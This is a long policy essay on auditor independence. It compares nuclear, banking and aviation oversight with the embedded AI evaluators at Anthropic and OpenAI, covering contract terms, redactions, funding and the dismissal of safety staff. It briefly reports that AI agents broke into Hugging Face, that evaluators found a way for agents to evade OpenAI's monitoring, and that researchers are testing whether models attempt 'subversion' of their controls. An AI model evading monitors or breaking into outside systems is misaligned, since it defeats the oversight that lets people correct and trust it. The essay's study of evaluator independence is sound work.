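| Boeing staff acting for the aviation regulator | Boeing | Boeing | Permanent colleagues |

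The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Power companies pay fees to the NRC, but they can't choose or dismiss an inspector, so the main threat to these inspectors' objectivity is familiarity. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant staff and requires them to disclose existing relationships. This can be awkward because inspectors usually live in the same communities as the staff. NRC (2026) also requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity".

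The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has always limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant, but it has doubled the limit from five years to ten. NRC (1997) reported that the five-year limit appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, and that it planned to try seven years. By 2022 the limit was seven years. In June 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) cited the burden of making inspectors move at least every seven years. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the Commission extended the limit to ten years that September because it was struggling to fill the posts.

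The Commission asked its staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment and retention, but not whether inspectors had become less objective. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists an investigation into inconsistent guidance on inspectors' tours and objectivity. The NRC takes familiarity seriously, but its limits are compromises between objectivity, experience and staffing, so they don't show how many years it takes for an inspector to become biased.

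The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), Beim's report found that many supervisors were reluctant to press banks to change. One supervisor told the researchers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in."

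Three weeks is too short to form the friendships that tour limits are designed to prevent. If the supervisor was right, newcomers were picking up an attitude already present in the office, and replacing them more often wouldn't have changed it. Some interviewees blamed supervisors' lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence, which more frequent rotation could make worse. But this testimony comes from people looking back on a disaster, and nobody measured how supervisors' decisions changed over time.

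Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power after the crisis, but complaints continued. The opening statement in *Senate Hearing 113-570* cited troubling allegations from former New York Fed employees about its examination teams and said that it seemed to be business as usual.

Boeing is the most extreme case, because its own employees do much of the checking for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). US law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing selects, pays and manages these employees, who are supposed to represent the regulator while they do this work. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more staff.

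Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

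In DeAngelo's terms, an employee is an auditor whose only client provides all of their income. An employer can also apply pressure in ways an ordinary client can't, because it controls the employee's promotions and other assignments. But employment doesn't explain everything that went wrong at Boeing. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers, who didn't work for Boeing, overruled the FAA's own specialists in the company's favour.

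### The case for long service

An auditor who knows a client well should also make fewer mistakes. DeAngelo's argument depends on this, since the later profits come from what the auditor learned in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should probably last longer than the one year they used in Gujarat when a client takes a lot of work to understand, as in financial auditing.

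Research on financial audits gives this some support. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud in company accounts was more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that it was more common after a long relationship. This may be because new auditors miss things, but companies planning fraud may also be more likely to change auditors, which would produce the same pattern.

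These findings don't necessarily conflict with those on factories. Short and colleagues found that teams whose auditors had more years of general experience on the job reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Teams with more training also reported more, but previous visits to the same factory were associated with fewer reported violations. Moving auditors between clients keeps their general experience and gives up only their knowledge of the particular client.

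The value of that knowledge depends on the work. An auditor can learn a checklist for fire exits quickly but may need years to understand a nuclear plant or a bank's trading business. Under the NRC's manual, an outgoing inspector and the replacement should overlap for about three months, so that some of the knowledge stays at the site.

### Which lessons apply to AI

DeAngelo's inequality applies to AI with little change, and AI evaluators are in a difficult position. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so an evaluator can't spread its work over 20 large clients. An evaluator that takes no fees can still lose access to private models and documents, and without them it may have little to report. The chance of discovery is also low when others can't see the same evidence.

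The laboratory findings on taking sides probably apply to AI audits too. The bias appeared in accounting cases where the rules gave no clear answer, and AI audits involve many such judgements. For instance, an evaluator has to decide how much computing power a credible attacker would use, or whether a missing experiment is a minor or a major problem. Someone who has spent months helping a company improve its safety case may sincerely lean towards the favourable answer.

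The Gujarat system will be harder to copy because it relied on settled measurements. The law limited smoke to 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and a second team could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later. If an auditor's readings were repeatedly far from the second team's, the auditor was probably careless or dishonest. Two honest teams testing an AI model can get very different scores because they used different software or budgets, as AISI's cyber tests showed. A bonus for matching the second team would therefore mostly reward evaluators for guessing what that team would do.

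Some questions about an AI audit have definite answers that a second team with access to the records could check now, such as which version of the model the auditor tested, how many trials were run and whether the report includes all of them. The team couldn't yet check in the same way whether the auditor was right to call the remaining risk low.

The estimate that returning auditors report 4% fewer violations also depends on the checklist staying the same. METR counts minor and significant issues in its reviews, but another evaluator might divide the same problems differently. A falling count therefore wouldn't show whether METR was becoming more lenient or Anthropic's reports were getting better.

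In Gujarat, more accurate audit reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that faced severe penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted. Accurate AI audits are likely to have a similar limit, because a company can ignore a bad result that leads to no penalty, delay or lost customers.

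## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let several outside organisations work inside them as embedded evaluators. These evaluators will see much more than someone who reviews a finished report. But they depend on the company for that access, and in some cases the company also approves their staff, chooses whom they interview or decides which evidence they can publish.

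### From promises to contracts

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

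Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators' open letter of 18 September, which more than 200 researchers signed, said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

In late September, President Donald Trump and AI executives signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not explain how evaluators should work.

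Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and is the only one in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

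A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models secretly work against their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models). Evaluators' terms vary widely, even at the same company.

| | Anthropic: METR | Anthropic: Accenture | OpenAI: Apollo Research | OpenAI: METR | OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI: Goodfire |
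|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic provides equipment and office space | Anthropic | Unclear | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Other ties | Earlier reviews; free use of models | Joint business group | Earlier joint research | Earlier joint exercise; free use of models | Second assessment planned | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
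| Duration | Unclear | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, then about eight in early 2027 | Unclear |
| Open to inspection | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Unsettled in October | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Saved versions of one model and records from its training | A few models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Models' internals, including during training |
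| Staff interviews | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Unclear | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest others | Unclear | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Unclear |
| Who chooses the questions | METR | Unclear | Agreed in advance | METR, within one agreed training run | Agreed in advance | Agreed in advance; the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic may redact narrow categories but has no veto | Unsettled; Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for a delay | Same as Apollo | Same as Apollo; also no results on internal-only models | Same as Apollo |
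| May the evaluator say that something was withheld? | Yes, and whether the redaction was justified | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the redaction is major | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions | Unclear |

### Who decides what to examine

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Because this remit is broad, METR should be able to follow up on unexpected findings. For example, if it saw signs in a log that staff had skipped a safety review, it could ask how often that happened.

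The evaluators at OpenAI have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. The team will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

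METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the four agreements but notes that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap because checking a company against its commitments is an auditor's most familiar job. If OpenAI promised that senior staff would see every failed safety test before a release, the four evaluators could do excellent work without anyone finding out whether OpenAI kept that promise.

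The rules on interviews are also much tighter at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. At OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore couldn't discuss a private worry about a safety test with Apollo's team without OpenAI knowing about the conversation.

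Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a chemist told an auditor that some volunteers in the weapon trial were not really unskilled. Under this rule, the auditor would need the volunteers' records or the company's confirmation before reporting it. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but a company that holds the only records can block a true finding by declining to confirm it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

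Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators investigate and gives each one different terms.

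OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

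OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, as its critics say. Transluce, one of the evaluators OpenAI chose, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. But a narrow scope doesn't make an evaluator biased about what it examines. Apollo could test its four claims rigorously and reach conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. The greater danger is that the public will treat four narrow assessments as approval of the whole company, much as pymetrics' customers could misread "independently audited".

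### Negotiations over what evaluators can publish

Amodei wrote in a September essay that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who were cited in a Reuters story (published by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

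The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A ban on individuals working at two companies would be fairly harmless. But if the ban covered whole organisations, each one would depend on a single company, which in DeAngelo's model gives an auditor the most reason to conceal a problem.

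Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For new evaluators, it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

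These replies don't necessarily contradict the story. Anthropic described its current talks with evaluators it already knew, while Reuters' sources described both companies' position on 5 October. OpenAI could also have given up the right to approve the full text but kept considerable control through redactions. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

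The METR agreement ten days later came much closer to Amodei's promise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that METR may publicly say whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

New evaluators start with less freedom. Anthropic says they need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship with the company. An inexperienced evaluator could also misread a test. But during that time Anthropic can block their reports, so a new evaluator may hope to earn more freedom by being agreeable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic promoted an evaluator to a higher tier for being skilled or for being agreeable.

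OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule will be hard to enforce when information is both embarrassing and useful to a rival, as details of a training mistake might be.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its assessment covers at least one such model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing, so this restriction could hide important problems. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. The committee could make OpenAI fix a problem, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

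Transluce will, however, publish a list of the extra access it requested and say whether OpenAI agreed. This is useful alongside disclosing redactions, because a report can have no redactions if the evaluator never saw the damaging documents.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

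Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He described outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals, even though Altman had already promised much more. OpenAI disputed Balesni and Korbak's characterisation and said it remained committed to embedded evaluators and was finalising contracts with them.

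When OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, all three former employees called them a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak described the original pledge as "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

Both accounts of the dismissals could be partly true. An employee can break a rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly than usual because it dislikes what the evaluator might learn. To judge the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

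Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make interviews less useful. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

### Commercial and personal ties

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that standard. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This seems like the kind of tie the September letter opposed.

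Accenture is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic for much of its revenue, but Arthur Andersen didn't depend on Enron for much of its revenue either. The people who run Accenture's partnership with Anthropic may care much more about this client than the firm as a whole does.

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund embedded evaluators. It is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust what they report. That is true, but it doesn't explain how Faculty will protect its judgement from Accenture's other interests in Anthropic.

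According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for its work with AI companies, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. The page also says that the companies have given METR access and free tokens. The tokens save METR money, but losing access would probably hurt it more than losing the tokens.

Individual METR staff can also have ties to the companies they assess. During METR's most recent assessment at Anthropic, one team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These steps go beyond the AEF-1 checklist, which doesn't cover job talks. But a colleague who reviews finished work may not notice questions that the first person never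 asked.

An evaluator that refuses company money has to find donors, and a donor could own shares in an AI company or have friends who run one. Anthropic's rule would exclude an evaluator that depended on grants from Anthropic, but it is less clear whether the rule would exclude one that depended on grants from an Anthropic shareholder. Donors would have less direct influence than a client who pays for each report, but evaluators should disclose their large donors and any ties they know their donors have to AI companies.

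Goodfire's work for OpenAI may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire later had to judge a model it had helped debug, it would be reviewing its own work.

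### What embedded evaluators have published so far

METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI before the recent agreements. For their August report on the Hugging Face incident, they planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

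OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions were affected by the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

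In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including a way for agents to avoid some of the monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this.

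OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for evading a monitor. But OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators were not allowed to say whether it had done so. They expected greater transparency in future.

METR's longest stay so far was at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before Amodei's September pledge and was separate from it.

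METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

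METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risks METR was studying. But because of the redactions, readers have to take the most important judgements largely on trust.

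Anthropic also withdrew a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR was able to disclose the withdrawal, which it could not always have done in its four-company exercise earlier in the year, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what the check would have found.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, published the same day, found a difference between the report's public and private versions, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version was less sure that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. It called a higher figure plausible, although its central estimate was slightly below two and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told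 readers more. METR could point out the difference only because it had access to the private report.

### Whether critical findings show independence

Embedded evaluators have published findings unfavourable to both OpenAI and Anthropic. They found faults in OpenAI's monitoring, and METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold. Evaluators who wrote only what the companies wanted would probably have left these findings out.

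METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is weaker evidence of independence. Although the estimate sounds alarming, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Amodei was already warning about the speed of AI progress. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and some investors would welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast.

Critical reports are evidence that an evaluator is impartial, and an example with invented percentages shows how strong that evidence might be. Suppose an impartial evaluator would publish a serious criticism in 80% of engagements like these, and one biased towards the company in 40%. If readers begin by thinking that either is equally likely, one critical report makes the odds 2 to 1 that the evaluator is impartial, and three separate reports make them 8 to 1. METR's two November reports are weaker evidence than two separate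 reports would be, because they came from the same assessment and drew on the same private data.

Contract terms are even weaker evidence of whether an evaluator is independent. They show what an evaluator may see and say, but bias affects how it interprets the evidence. Two evaluators with identical contracts could disagree about whether a gap in the same test is serious or minor. As the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest, refusing payment can't rule out bias in METR or Transluce. OpenAI's control over Apollo's interviews also doesn't show that Apollo will be lenient.

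Contracts also leave out what each side expects to happen later. METR has said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an evaluator with a strong contractual right to criticise may hesitate to use it, and outsiders would see only a report with no complaints.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can judge their work. This would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view of difficult judgements. In METR's acceleration assessment, the published figures let outsiders question whether 1.9 was a fair estimate, but redactions kept them from checking most of the evidence that METR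 had found most persuasive.

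## Which safeguards help a collaborating auditor stay independent?

METR takes no money from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it needs their permission to see anything private, some of its staff are close to people at AI companies, and both companies can redact its reports. Each of these threats to its independence needs its own safeguards.

### Dependence on fees

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund to which companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them, so evaluators could criticise a company without risking a fee from it.

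The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for pooled payment, but it tested pooled payment together with random assignment and repeat measurements. The AI fund would also be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. Industry would also help write the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator, so companies could lobby to exclude the strictest evaluators even if they could no longer choose their own. Under the fund's formula, a company that rents its computing power might pay far less than a rival that builds data centres to train a similar model, because renting involves little capital spending.

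The main shortage may now be auditors rather than money. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the whole field has only a few dozen organisations. If only three of them can test the chemical weapon claim properly, choosing auditors at random from a fund's list won't achieve much.

Donations can also come from inside the industry. The Decoder reports that Brundage's institute, AVERI, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. interface's *Position Statement* argues for grants from the EU and its member states and a clear accreditation scheme. Public funding keeps auditors from depending on companies for money, but a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed may not welcome unfavorable audit findings either.

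*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring AI companies to buy liability insurance and having the insurers assess them. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has reason to want accurate audits. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. He concedes that the incentive fails for extreme catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for the losses. Those risks matter most in frontier AI audits. Insurers also lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Brundage and colleagues considered insurers, levies and public funds but recommended none of them because there was so little evidence.

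The company may choose the auditor no matter who pays. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation but would apparently let them pick which one. Weil compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. A regulator could instead assign evaluators at random from a qualified list and let the company object only by naming a specific conflict. Some companies would then get an evaluator who had to learn their systems from scratch. A company could also hinder an evaluator it didn't want by answering questions slowly.

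Auditors in other fields often have to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their annual fees, so that they can afford to lose any one of them. This is hard in frontier AI. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, and an evaluator paid equally by all six, with no other income, would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and note that having clients outside frontier AI would make a limit easier to meet. But Arthur Andersen would easily have met such a limit with Enron, so the limit should apply to the audit team's income as well as the firm's. Free use of models should also count as income.

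Brundage and colleagues also want strict boundaries between auditing and other work, such as consulting. If auditors can't sell other services to the AI company they audit, the company can't threaten to withdraw that business, though research is divided on whether the American ban for financial auditors works. A ban would also exclude some large firms that have the staff to do audits. It should continue for a year or two after the audit, because otherwise a firm could audit a company leniently and sell it consulting a month later.

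### Fear of losing access

In its report on four AI companies, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons of their capabilities or safety. It mentions this when explaining how its need for good relationships affected the exercise. Nobody had paid METR to omit the comparisons, so a different funding model would not have led it to include them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and set their extent. The House bill would give verifiers of the largest developers a right to see unredacted records and question staff. Verifiers would have to describe any serious limit on their access in their reports, and a company that broke the access rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)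 shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to House committees the same day.

Until there is a law, a contract can guarantee access for a fixed term and require the company to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early. Standard public terms would also make it harder for companies to shop around for the evaluator who asks for the least. The terms need to be specific, because a company can grant full access but leave too little time to use it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel through which evaluators could report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

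Guaranteed access creates a security risk, because every evaluator that holds a company's secrets is another target for attackers. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Some evaluators need less access to AI companies than others do. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research writes that losing its official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. Redwood can therefore risk annoying a company more easily than an organisation whose main product is reviews of private evidence.

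### Familiarity

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, has two rules to keep auditors from becoming too close to their clients. The partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave the audit after five years, though their firm can stay. There is also a one-year cooling-off period if a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or one of its top finance officers, during which the firm can't audit that client.

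*U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that companies discovered and announced more errors in past accounts after a new partner took over, but new errors did not become rarer. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied a similar rotation rule in China and found that auditors required more corrections in both the old partner's last year and the new partner's first. The increase in the last year suggests that rotation works partly because the outgoing partner knows someone else will soon review the work.

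Evidence for cooling-off periods is less direct. Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger unexplained accounting adjustments, a possible sign of manipulated profits. But they did not test whether a cooling-off period would have prevented this.

A five-year limit on an evaluator's time with one company would do little in AI, where the oldest company safety framework dates from September 2023. A much shorter limit would quickly exhaust the supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff, and its team at OpenAI has six people. Replacing all six every year would go through Apollo's entire staff in about three years, even if everyone had the right skills. Moving evaluators between companies would spread the work, but companies already worry that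 evaluators will take secrets to rivals.

A more practical rule would be to replace two of the six members each year, so that the team always includes some people who are new to the company and some who know its systems. The company could still undermine this by dealing mainly with the longest-serving members.

Long cooling-off periods are just as hard to apply. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let recent company employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for the subcontractor, and suggest requiring the lead to sign the findings. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require everyone else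 on the audit to disclose theirs.

METR could reduce its familiarity with AI company staff by moving out of the research centre it shares with some of them, which would be less disruptive than replacing its experts. Existing friendships would remain, so METR would still need to disclose them and keep the people involved away from the most sensitive judgements.

### Self-review

The House bill would create a self-review problem of its own. After a verifier recommended corrections, the company would have 14 days to describe its response. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate, so it would in effect be reviewing its own advice.

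To keep auditors from judging their own advice, an audit organisation could have one team advise the company and a separate team judge the result. This requires more staff, and the two teams may still share a boss who wants the advice to look good. No study has measured how well this separation works in AI audits. For a serious fault, it would be safer for a different organisation to judge the repair.

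Evaluators can also register a plan before they see any results, stating the question, the tests and the result that would count as a failure. If an evaluator later dropped an awkward test or changed the pass mark, readers could see the change. Medical research offers some evidence that registration affects what gets reported. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 reported a benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register trials in advance. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

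If the plan were public, the company would know what to prepare for, so the evaluator should deposit a sealed copy with a third party and publish it with the report. The plan must also allow embedded evaluators to follow up unexpected evidence, which is a large part of their job. The report can label such findings as unplanned. The plan still needs to be specific, because almost any later choice would fit a plan as vague as "we will test the safeguards".

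Re-checks by a second auditor make it riskier to hide a problem. If the second auditor repeats a random 20% of the first auditor's tests, the chance of catching a single misreported result is 20%, and the chance of catching at least one of three is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). As in Gujarat, re-checks work best for definite facts, such as how often a model refused a request. The second auditor also needs access to the same material, which doubles the number of outsiders who hold it.

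The House bill would let the supervising federal official order a further assessment to validate an earlier one. But it would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection might attract more organisations to the work, but in terms of DeAngelo's inequality, it would reduce what an auditor stands to lose by concealing a problem.

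### Control over publication

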